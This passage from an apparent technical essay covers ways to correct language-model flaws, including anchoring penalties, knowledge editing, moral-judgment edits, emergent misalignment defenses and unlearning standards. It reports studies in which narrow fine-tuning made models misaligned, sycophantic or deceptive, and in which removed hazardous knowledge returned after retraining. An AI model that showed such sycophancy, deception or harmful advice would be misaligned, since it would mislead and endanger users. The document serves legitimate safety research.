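The larger experiments trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on navigation, medical questions or puzzles, giving nine combinations. The table shows the largest relative drop that each method caused on any of ten outside benchmarks, leaving out runs that learned too little of the new task.

| Method | Inputs used for the penalty | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
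| GSPO | none | 53.2% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | current task's prompts | 36.0% |
| GSPO with EWC | curated images and questions | 94.1% |
| GSPO with output anchoring | curated images and questions | 20.2% |
| GSPO with output anchoring | random tokens | 9.1% |

With random anchors, the worst drop in each of the nine combinations ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. The ranking of methods was much the same across three training seeds on one combination. The comparison with CPO, which lost up to 64.7%, is less informative. The experiment had no earlier task, so the researchers split each run into three segments and penalized movement of the weights between them. This restricts the weights based on the new task, which is not how CPO is meant to work.

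EWC's failure is harder to explain. *CFA* attributes it to Fisher values that go out of date as the weights move. Yet a frozen quadratic version of the paper's own penalty differed from the exact value by only about 5% late in training. The researchers didn't run this test on EWC, so its approximation may have been much worse.

The rows of the table differ in several ways, but one set of navigation runs comes closer to isolating the effect of the inputs. With ordinary KL, the worst drop was 33.2% on the current task's prompts, 14.5% on random tokens and 15.3% on curated inputs. The first run used GRPO and the other two used GSPO, which lost 27.9% with no penalty. KL therefore helped somewhat when applied to other inputs, and it worked about equally well whether or not those inputs were meaningful. With random tokens, weighting positions by w reduced the worst drop to 5.8%, and the embedding-based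 penalty reduced it to 3.5%. However, the weighted KL version learned navigation better, reaching 91.9% accuracy compared with 87.0% for the embedding-based penalty.

The theory doesn't fully account for these results. Random anchors contain no images, so they never pass through the part of the model that processes images. According to the paper's analysis, anchors can't protect trainable weights that they don't pass through, yet the image benchmarks held up well.

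Corrections to language models may benefit less from anchoring. In four text-only models, the worst drop from RL alone was 7.2%, which anchoring cut to 1.7%. Supervised fine-tuning does more damage, so anchoring has more room to help. Fine-tuning the smallest vision-language model on medical questions reduced its counting score by 78.8%. With random anchors, the drop was 18.9% when calculated from the reported scores (the paper's text gives 9.1%), and accuracy on the medical questions fell only from 95.1% to 92.5%.

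### Where chosen prompts do better

Curated anchors did better than random ones when the set was small. With 320 anchors, the worst drop on navigation was 9.3% for curated anchors and 14.6% for random ones. With 640, it was 25.5% for curated and 8.6% for random. The curated result rose and fell as the set grew, so a single run at each size gives only a rough idea of the size at which random anchors become better.

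Curated anchors also protected the abilities they covered. The curated set contained documents and text, and the model lost 0.9% on a text-recognition test, compared with 7.4% with random anchors. The set didn't cover diagrams, and on a diagram-reading test the model lost 6.5% with curated anchors but improved slightly with random ones.

A second small experiment measured κ directly in a network given ten abilities, with a curated pool built from six of them. In the "spread" setting, each ability used many input directions and overlapped little with the new task. In the "concentrated" setting, each used few directions and some overlapped strongly with the new task. The table shows the worst κ in each group with practically unlimited anchors; lower is better.

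| Abilities | Curated anchors | Random anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, in the pool | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Spread, outside the pool | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Concentrated, in the pool | 5.8 | 24.7 |
| Concentrated, outside the pool | 88 | 9.4 |

κ also ranked the abilities by how much accuracy they lost, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That figure relied on knowing which directions training had taken. When the researchers estimated the directions beforehand, the correlation was about 0.64, so κ would be less useful for forecasting damage.

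Random anchors can't prevent damage to abilities that overlap with the new task. *CFA* divides a weight change into a part that changes the outputs on the new task and a part that doesn't, which comes from sampling noise, weight decay or the workings of the optimizer. Ideally, a penalty can remove the second part without affecting what the model learns. But the first part may also damage a closely related ability. For example, training a language model on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped lowered its score on ordinary grade-school math from 25.5 to 13.8. Avoiding such damage requires either giving up some of the change or using information about the related ability to find another way to make it.

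Corrections are especially likely to have this problem. For sycophancy, disagreements with and without evidence look much alike, and random tokens contain no information that distinguishes them.

### Evidence from self-distillation

Anchors may still be needed when a model is trained on its own answers. Such training reduces forgetting in many experiments, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested one form of it, *on-policy self-distillation*, and found that it still caused a great deal of forgetting. In this method, the model writes a reply, and a second copy of the model, the teacher, receives extra information such as feedback on that reply. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.

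Researchers trained a model on math, science, tool use and coding, in that order, with either self-distillation or GRPO. Self-distillation with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on math compared with GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, it had fallen to 34.4% on math and to 9.9% on tool use, compared with the untrained model's 48.9% on tool use. A version whose teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at every step collapsed to nearly zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category. Both methods trained on the model's own replies, so the source of the replies can't explain the difference.

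The pattern of losses also matters for choosing anchors. Wang and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far each test was from the training data. After self-distillation on a single subject, the model mostly improved on very similar tests and very distant ones, and its largest losses were on tests in between. After math training with the frozen teacher, for instance, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on a set of difficult science questions and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles. They suggest that such tasks are close enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit. If corrections have the same effect, a developer who tests only near-copies of the target prompts and a few unrelated benchmarks could miss the worst damage.

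### Choosing anchors for a correction

For sycophancy, the most valuable anchors are probably conversations that resemble the target inputs but call for the original behavior. These include conversations in which the user brings good evidence, is right from the start, or asks for reassurance without making a factual claim. The developer should first check the original model's replies for faults, because the penalty would preserve them. Someone has to write or collect these prompts, but the results with 320 curated anchors suggest that a few hundred may be enough to help.

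Also measuring the change on random strings is meant to protect abilities that nobody thought to list. This adds little training time, about 11% per step in the vision-language experiments. It can slightly hinder the correction because it also penalizes some of the movement the correction needs. In the experiment with ten abilities, it lowered accuracy on the new task by 1 to 3 points.

Mixing curated and random anchors looks better than using either alone. With half the weight on each kind, κ for any ability is at most twice the smaller of the two values it would have with each kind alone. In the concentrated setting above, the worst κ across the ten abilities would be 88 with curated anchors alone and 24.7 with random anchors alone, but at most about 19 with the mixture.

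The final test should use different prompts from the anchors. Training has pushed the model to match the original on the anchors, so testing on them will tend to make the correction look smaller than it is.

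## How far a correction should spread

A correction can be too small. If a chatbot stopped giving in to one message insisting that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but still gave in when the user reworded it, the correction would look almost perfect on any measure that compares outputs or answers.

Penalizing weight distance tends to spread a correction to similar inputs, while penalizing output changes at those inputs tends to limit the spread. In the two-weight example, the target input was (1, 1) and the smallest weight change was (−0.5, −0.5). That change also lowers the score on a nearby input, (1, 0.9), by 0.95, almost as much as on the target. A weight change of (9, −10) also corrects the target and leaves the nearby input's score unchanged, but it is 19 times as long.

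Whether a correction should also lower the score of a nearby input depends on what that input is. The score should fall if the input is a rewording of the target but stay the same if it is a message from a user who has good evidence, even though the arithmetic is identical in both cases.

### Facts that should change together

Correcting a fact should also change the answers that follow from it. A model that learns Lionel Messi has left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami should change its answers about his league and the country he lives in, but not about his nationality. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these changes *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*.

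"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" tested editing methods on questions one or two logical steps away from the edited fact. It counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows accuracy on GPT-2, an early open model, for ROME, MEMIT, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn a gradient into a local edit. The example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

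| What the test checks | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two steps, through the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two steps, through another subject | The sibling of the founder of Prince's record label | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

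The last row is the most worrying because the edited models kept fewer than 40% of their correct answers about the same person on facts unrelated to the edit. The edits therefore spread too little in some ways and too much in others.

Researchers disagree about which ripple effects are hardest to produce. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical consequences as the hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) instead identifies two-step questions, and reports that performance falls as the number of steps grows. In the table, MEND did worst on two-step questions, while the other two methods did worst on logical consequences.

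Facts about well-known subjects are harder to correct because more facts depend on them. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open model, with the editing method ROME, accuracy on the logical consequences of the edits was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. In samples of failed questions from three models edited with ROME, the models repeated their original answer only 20.5 to 27% of the time. Otherwise they declined to answer, gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text.

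The best results came from a method that changes no weights at all. It puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and lets the model work out the rest. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this beat ROME by an average of 29 points. Its weight distance is zero, yet its effects reached more of the facts that should have changed. (It works only while the new fact remains in the prompt, so it isn't a lasting correction.)

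Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit broke the most, at 71.2%. The keys it preserves usually come from general Wikipedia text, so preserving them may do little to protect facts close to the edit.

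Huang and colleagues also prove a result that generalizes the two-weight example. Let W + Δ be the edited weight matrix of one layer. If it must return the value v₁ for key k₁ and v₂ for key k₂, then

**‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖W + Δ‖ · ‖k₁ − k₂‖,**

where ‖W + Δ‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. (Their theorem covers any number of keys.) When a model represents two facts almost identically, giving them very different values takes large weights. This matches a pattern in their measurements, in which edits broke more of the facts that should have stayed the same when those facts had keys close to the edited one.

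### Editing a moral judgment

Most corrections that developers care about concern judgments rather than facts about musicians and footballers. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgments. Its dataset has more than 1,200 edits, each replacing a conventional judgment with an unconventional one. In one edit, for example, cheating on an exam shows "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The edits draw on four ethical traditions: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism.

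After each edit, the model was tested for the new judgment on the original wording, on a rewording of the action ("bending the rules during an exam"), and on a rewording of only the verb ("showcases" in place of "demonstrates"). These are average scores on GPT2-XL, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
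| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC (sends matching inputs to a second model) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE (puts examples of the edit in the prompt) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ROME does badly when the action is reworded, because it ties the new judgment to the key of one phrase and a reworded action produces a different key. A model edited this way calls cheating creative but still calls bending the rules dishonest. A developer who tests only the wording used for the edit would see perfect results and miss this failure. LoRA does not depend on one phrase in this way, and it spread the new judgment much more evenly.

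All five methods had almost no measured effect on judgments about other actions, but that is weak evidence that they did not change those judgments. Ripa and Davies's first test gave every method the same score, so they switched to measuring the absolute change in a token's probability. That change can be tiny even when an unlikely judgment has become many times more likely. Ripa and Davies also describe their prompts as limited.

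CounterMoral's tests also check only whether a correction carries over to rewordings. If a model is corrected to describe cheating on exams as creative, should its judgments of plagiarism, or of a student who bribes an examiner, also become more favorable? CounterMoral doesn't provide answers to such questions, and it's hard to see how anyone could write answers that everybody accepted.

### Why logic doesn't settle which beliefs to give up

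Philosophers have studied a version of this problem under the name *belief revision*, the study of how a rational agent should take in new information. The classic account is AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language and requires them to stay consistent. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent should make the smallest change, which in AGM theory means giving up as little of value as possible.

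Suppose a model holds three beliefs:

1. Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain.
2. Everyone who plays for Paris Saint-Germain lives in France.
3. Messi lives in France.

A developer now corrects the third belief, because Messi lives in the United States. The first two beliefs imply the third, so the model can't keep both of them. It could conclude that Messi has changed clubs, or that not every player lives in France. Each option restores consistency by giving up one more belief, and logic gives no reason to prefer either. In AGM theory, the choice depends on a ranking of beliefs by importance, which has to come from outside logic.

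Philosophers have proposed many standards for deciding which beliefs to give up, but none has won general acceptance. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing inherits this difficulty. Even a simple edit can leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so a later question about Obama's nationality has no obvious correct answer.

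Edits also come without context, which leaves unclear what other facts should change with them. A typical test tells the model only that the Space Needle is in London. If somebody moved the tower there, Seattle's skyline has changed, but if it was always there, the model is wrong about the history of both cities.

Hase and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning as their standard because it handles degrees of belief, whereas AGM theory has only belief and disbelief. But what a Bayesian agent should conclude depends on what it believed before. A model that learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should revise its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but even experts find it hard to agree on how much.

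To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues generated sentences about people and places from Wikidata, a public database, and set the dependencies between facts themselves. For example, studying at a school of architecture made someone likely to be an architect. They trained a language model on these sentences from scratch, fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, and gave both the same edits. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian model's. The researchers could measure this only because they had specified how each fact should affect the others, which nobody has done for the real world.

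They also point out that almost all editing tests turn a true belief into a false one, as CounterMoral turns conventional judgments into odd ones. Earlier work found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so the scores above may overstate how well real corrections work.

### When training spreads too far

The effects of training can also spread far beyond what the developer intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence, for example, as a way to make money quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training domain. The content of the bad answers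 must also fall outside that domain, and the change must not simply reflect lost ability.

These experiments trained models to have a flaw rather than correcting one. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, they found almost no emergent misalignment, so a developer who trains on good answers has less reason to fear it. The experiments are still relevant to corrections because they show that a few thousand narrow examples can change behavior on very different inputs.

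Training examples with nothing wrong in them can also have this effect. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to find greatest common divisors. In some of the examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at math, but it also became more sycophantic and was more likely to confirm wrong answers, including false claims about capital cities and medicine. The examples used to correct some other fault could easily contain a similar pattern.

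A preference for small weight changes may make this worse. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller weight change than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain. The general solution was also more stable. When a KL penalty kept the misalignment narrow during training, a little further training without the penalty was enough for it to spread. In the two-weight example too, the correction that spares the nearby input requires a much larger weight change than the one that spreads.

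Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They found none that was clearly better aligned at the same or lower training loss. In most cases, misalignment on general questions grew as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. Stopping training early would limit the spread, but the model would also learn less of what it was meant to learn.

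### How much of the effect is on the surface

Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back.

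The good answers turned out to be much longer than the bad ones. After the lengths were matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Earlier work had also reported a sudden change in the LoRA weights that marked the onset of misalignment, but the weight changes in this experiment did not line up with behavior.

This is a warning for anyone making corrections, because the phase with good advice was itself a correction. A developer who had tested only the first version would have concluded that 40 examples were enough for a lasting fix. A simple precaution is to match the length and format of the corrected answers to those of the flawed ones.

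Measurement adds more uncertainty. Domingues and colleagues point out that reported misalignment rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate could behave quite differently, so a developer who compares two corrections by a single misalignment score could miss that one made the model deceptive and the other made it abusive.

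### Defenses during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of containing the spread, including two of the penalties described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly bad answers, in separate runs for code, law, medicine and security. They then tested each model with general questions, to measure how far the misalignment had spread, and with new questions from the training domain, to check whether the model had learned the behavior in its training data. They treated this narrow behavior as the change a customer had asked for, so a good defense would leave it in place.

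They tried these defenses:

- A KL penalty compared the model with the original on the training data itself.
- LDIFS penalized changes to internal features on the same data.
- Persona vectors added a direction associated with an "evil" character to the model's activations during training, so that training had less reason to move the weights that way.
- Inoculation prompting told the model during training that it was an evil assistant, and left this instruction out afterwards.
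- Extra data mixed in ordinary helpful answers, equal to 5% of the training set.

They chose the extra data in three ways. One was at random, from a public set of harmless questions and answers. Another kept the random questions but had the original model write the answers. The third scored each example by

**(average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε),**

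where the loss is low when a model finds the answer likely, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer. The misaligned models came from the other domains, so the method needed no advance knowledge of the new data. Many top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

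The table shows the results for legal advice, as percentages of answers.

| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| LDIFS | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Persona vectors | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| Extra data, random | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
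| Extra data, original model's answers | 2.5 | 14.5 | 23.4 |
| Extra data, selected | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

The KL penalty stopped most of the spread, but it also removed more than half of the behavior the training was supposed to produce. This would be expected, because the penalty applies to the training inputs, where the model is meant to change. Selected data cut the spread further and left the trained behavior almost intact. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. A second KL run at the same strength gave 3.0% and 9.2%.

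Changing the strength of the KL penalty on the training data didn't help with legal advice. At a third of the strength, 18.4% of general answers were still misaligned, and at three times the strength, the trained behavior vanished. But with insecure code, the weaker penalty cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and kept the trained behavior at 50.2%, compared with 51.6% without a defense. The penalty can therefore sometimes reduce general misalignment while preserving the trained behavior, but a developer has to test different strengths to find out.

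The LDIFS penalty on feature distance had almost no effect in any domain, although it had protected other abilities in image models. Varying its strength a hundredfold made no difference, and the trained behavior didn't fall either. The penalty may have been too weak throughout that range, in which case the result is little evidence about penalizing feature distance in general.

The KL penalty had a similar effect on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On legal advice, it reduced general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% and the trained behavior from 31.3% to 7.7%. Selecting the extra data mattered less, with general misalignment at 4.0% for selected data and 3.2% for random data. Answers written by the original model did about as well on misalignment and left only 1.7% of general answers incoherent, compared with 6.6% for selected data. Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected data as the best overall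 choice. For the larger model, though, the original model's answers look at least as good, and using them doesn't require misaligned models for scoring.

### When a penalty blocks learning

A defense that developers apply to every fine-tuning run also has to let harmless training succeed. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three versions with altered symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0 to 1%, the same as with no training. LDIFS and the extra data did not interfere with learning the task.

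Yet the KL penalty did no harm on a question-answering task in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and adding the KL penalty raised that to 44.6%. Both tasks were new to the model, so novelty alone can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the redefined symbols contradict predictions the model makes with near certainty, so the correct answers start with tiny probabilities, which a KL penalty tends to keep low. In the Faroese task, the answer is a phrase from a passage in the prompt, and the original model may already give it a fairly high probability.

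If this is right, a KL penalty on the training data will interfere most with correcting confident mistakes, which are often the ones a developer most wants to fix.

### The same penalty on different inputs

In other experiments, a KL penalty worked better than adding data. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm within medicine using about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data didn't contain the harm enough, and giving them more weight prevented the spread but weakened the medical behavior too. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better trade-off than either approach and beat several more complicated methods.

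This result looks like the opposite of what Kaczér and colleagues found, but the two penalties used different inputs. Theirs compared the models on the bad legal advice, where it directly opposed the training, while the penalty in the Qwen3-8B experiment compared them on ordinary conversations, where nothing was supposed to change.

The extra data also differed in quality, though the amounts were similar (300 examples and 270, which is 5% of 5,400). The 300 helpful answers came from a dataset that ranks pairs of answers, and some of the preferred ones were good only compared with the alternative. Mixing them in taught the model those answers. The KL penalty used them only to compare the new model with the original, so their flaws mattered less. A more varied safety dataset did better when mixed in. Neither experiment applied a KL penalty to examples selected by Kaczér and colleagues' score,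 which would be a natural next test.

The choice of inputs also determined how far the protection spread. The researchers tried to stop sycophancy that came from greatest common divisor problems by using examples in which the model rejects false claims about capital cities. These examples gave little protection on the greatest common divisor problems themselves, where only examples of the same kind of problem worked. Results in this setting varied a lot between runs, but they fit the general pattern that protection weakens as inputs become less alike.

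### Deciding which changes to allow

No distance can determine which of these changes a developer should want. It is a success when a correction spreads from one wording to another, and a failure when bad legal advice spreads to bad advice about everything, yet both are changes on inputs outside the training set. The spillover theorem in Awasthi and colleagues' work has the same limitation, because it gives a lower bound on how much other outputs move but doesn't establish whether they should.

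The developer therefore has to supply that judgment as part of the problem. One way is to write two lists and give each its own term in the penalized form:

**minimize flaw loss on inputs that should change + λ · D(new, original) on inputs that should not.**

Rewordings and logical consequences go into the first term, so D no longer counts them as damage. For sycophancy, the first list would include baseless pushback on many subjects, in many tones and at different points in a conversation. The second would include the conversations suggested earlier as anchors. Some cases belong on neither list until somebody decides where to put them. For example, when a user shares a mediocre poem and hopes for praise, reasonable developers could disagree about how much blunter the corrected model should be.

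Huang and colleagues' method for editing facts uses logical rules to list the related facts that should change with each edit, and collects other facts that should stay the same. It then computes new values for all the changing facts together, limiting the change more tightly for facts whose keys resemble those of the facts to be kept. This improved both kinds of score by at least 7%.

Their method also checks, before changing any weights, whether the planned values would produce the intended answers, and makes no edit if too many would fail. A developer correcting behavior could adopt a similar rule. If training can't satisfy both lists, the model may represent some of the listed inputs too similarly for a small change to separate them. The developer can then accept some spillover, leave part of the flaw in place, or allow a much larger weight change, like the one from (−0.5, −0.5) to (9,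 −10).

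## Unlearning: whether to compare with the original model or a retrained one

In unlearning research, the corrected model should match a model trained without the offending data, however much that model differs from the original. Even an off-target answer should therefore change if leaving out the data would have changed it, and otherwise stay the same.

The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. *Exact unlearning* retrains the model from scratch on the retain set. *Approximate unlearning* adjusts the original model's weights to approximate the retrained model, using much less computation. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of exact unlearning that also reduces computation. The developer splits the data into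 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. Removing an example then requires retraining only one of these models, though even that may take too much computation.

### What it means to match a retrained model

Retraining twice with different random seeds gives two slightly different models, so the formal standard compares probability distributions over models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. For every set R of possible models,

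**Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,**

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1, δ is zero and half of all retrained models have some property, then at most 55.3% of unlearned models can have it.

Sometimes this standard requires no change. A classifier retrained without a particular photograph of a cat will probably still recognize that cat, because it has learned from photographs of other cats. An example's *memorization score* is the probability that a model gets it right when trained on it, minus the probability when trained without it. If the examples in the forget set have scores near zero and little influence on other predictions, the original model already meets the standard.

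That result may satisfy someone who wants their data deleted, but not a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore propose two terms. *Untraining* aims to match a model trained without the forget set. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, aims to match a model trained without any examples of the behavior, including those missing from the forget set. Suppose a model learned to flatter users from 10,000 examples, and the developer has found 100 of them. Retraining without those 100 would probably leave the flattery almost intact, so the developer needs unlearning.

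### What the losses compare

Methods for approximate unlearning usually minimize a sum that Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write as

**average forget loss on the forget set + λ · average retain loss on the retain set.**

The table shows five versions. Two come from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) and one from *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025). Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer or the actual text.

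| Method | On the forget set | On the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raise cross-entropy | Lower cross-entropy |
| MaxEnt | Move the output probabilities toward uniform, measured by KL | Lower cross-entropy |
| SCRUB | Raise KL from the original model | Keep KL from the original model low, and lower cross-entropy |
| NPO | Make the text less probable than the original model did | Usually lower cross-entropy |
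| RMU | Push internal activations toward a random direction | Keep activations close to the original model's |

GradDiff and MaxEnt never compare the new model with the original. SCRUB and NPO compare the two models' output probabilities, and RMU's retain loss is a functional distance on internal features. None of the five penalizes weight distance directly, but Pal and colleagues note that developers usually keep unlearning short because too much training on the forget loss can ruin the model, and short training also limits how far the weights move.

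None of these losses includes a retrained model, so they don't specify how much forgetting is enough. If a retrained model would give a forgotten example a probability of 0.6, its cross-entropy loss on that example would be 0.51. A method that raises the loss to 5 makes the model worse on that example than a model that never saw it.

### The original model as the comparison

A developer always has the original model and can run it on any input. That model is the obvious comparison on off-target inputs, but not on target inputs, where it has the flaw being corrected.

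It is harder to know what to do about inputs close to the target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested unlearning on three kinds of text: the text to forget, other text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia. When RMU was used to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose roughly 10,000-fold on the text to forget and 100-fold on the related text, but stayed the same on the general text. A retain set of only general text would not have shown the damage to the related text.

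Comparing with the original model on the related text would count the entire 100-fold increase as damage. A model that had never seen the hazardous material might also do somewhat worse on that text, but only retraining could show how much worse.

### The retrained model as the comparison

The best argument for using a retrained model is that it determines how much related knowledge should disappear along with the target, independent of the developer's preferences. But retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, and the developer may not have the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may come from so many different examples that no natural subset of the data could be left out to remove them.

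Even if retraining were practical, different runs would produce different models. A developer who compares a corrected model with a single retrained one will count differences that come only from the random seed. It would be fairer to first measure the distance between two retrained models and treat that as the disagreement to expect by chance.

The original model and the forget set may also not be enough to determine what retraining would produce. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) illustrates this with a simple classifier whose threshold is the lowest positive example in its training data. If one dataset has positive examples at 3, 4 and 10, and another has them at 3, 9 and 10, both produce a threshold of 3. After the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the trained classifier and the deleted example are the same in both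 cases, so a method limited to them has no way to distinguish the two. The paper proves that no useful method with only this information can guarantee the same result as retraining for every dataset and deletion request. A developer can avoid the problem by storing some of the old data, as knowledge-adaptation priors do.

Thudi and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model's weights can't prove which data went into it because different datasets can produce the same weights. They show that for standard models and datasets, a developer can replace the examples in a training step with others that produce nearly the same update. A dishonest developer could then leave the model unchanged and claim it was trained without the example it was supposed to forget. They conclude that an auditor has to examine the unlearning procedure, not just the resulting model. This is a serious problem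 for anyone who must prove they deleted personal data, but it matters less to a developer correcting a behavior, who cares about what the model does and not where its weights came from.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a standard that needs no retrained model. It requires that the model's outputs barely depend on whether an example came from the retain data alone or from a mixture that includes the forget data. The standard is easier to check, but it doesn't show which related abilities a retrained model would have lost.

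Retraining is also hard to apply as a standard when a flaw doesn't come from a particular set of examples. OpenAI believed that several changes to GPT-4o's training had combined to make it sycophantic. The equivalent of retraining without the forget set would be to rerun the update with a better reward, but nobody could be sure in advance which reward would be better.

### The original model without the flaw

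The third candidate is the original model conditioned on the flaw's absence, which is the smallest complete correction by reverse KL. It requires neither the training data nor retraining, and it is unique for any prompt on which the original model sometimes avoids the flaw. But someone has to be able to recognize the flaw in an output, which is feasible for insults, harder for sycophancy, and impossible for a privacy violation that consists of having used someone's data at all.

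Conditioning also gives the wrong result when the aim is to remove knowledge. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.03. Conditioning on not giving the correct answer raises the probability of each wrong option to one third. The model never picks the correct option, so anyone who asks often enough can work out the answer. A model that had never learned the answer might guess, giving each option a probability of 0.25.

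In this example, the guessing model is also closer to the original, with a reverse KL of 1.27 nats compared with 2.41 for the conditioned model. Conditioning is the smallest change that makes the correct answer impossible, but removing the knowledge doesn't require that, since a random guess is sometimes correct. Pal and colleagues accordingly treat 25% accuracy, not zero, as perfect unlearning on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge.

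The best comparison depends on what is wrong with the original model. If it gives a kind of reply it shouldn't, such as an insult, the conditioned model is a good target. If it has knowledge it shouldn't, a retrained model is closer to the goal, even if the developer can only guess how that model would behave.

### Whether the flaw is gone or hidden

A corrected model can match its comparison model at first and still regain the flaw after further training. Siddiqui and colleagues studied this with image classifiers small enough to retrain. In one test, the forget set was 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. A retrained classifier gets nearly all typical photographs right anyway, so they leave little to measure, but it recognized only about half of the unusual ones. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%. After further training on the retain set alone, accuracy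 for those methods returned to nearly 100%, while the retrained classifier stayed at about 50%.

The methods that failed in this way had moved the weights only a short distance from the original, and those that moved them further generally resisted better. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried pushing the weights away, either by adding random noise and then retraining on the retain set, or by adding a term that rewards distance from the original, the reverse of L2-SP. Both made the forgetting last much longer than earlier methods, though the methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

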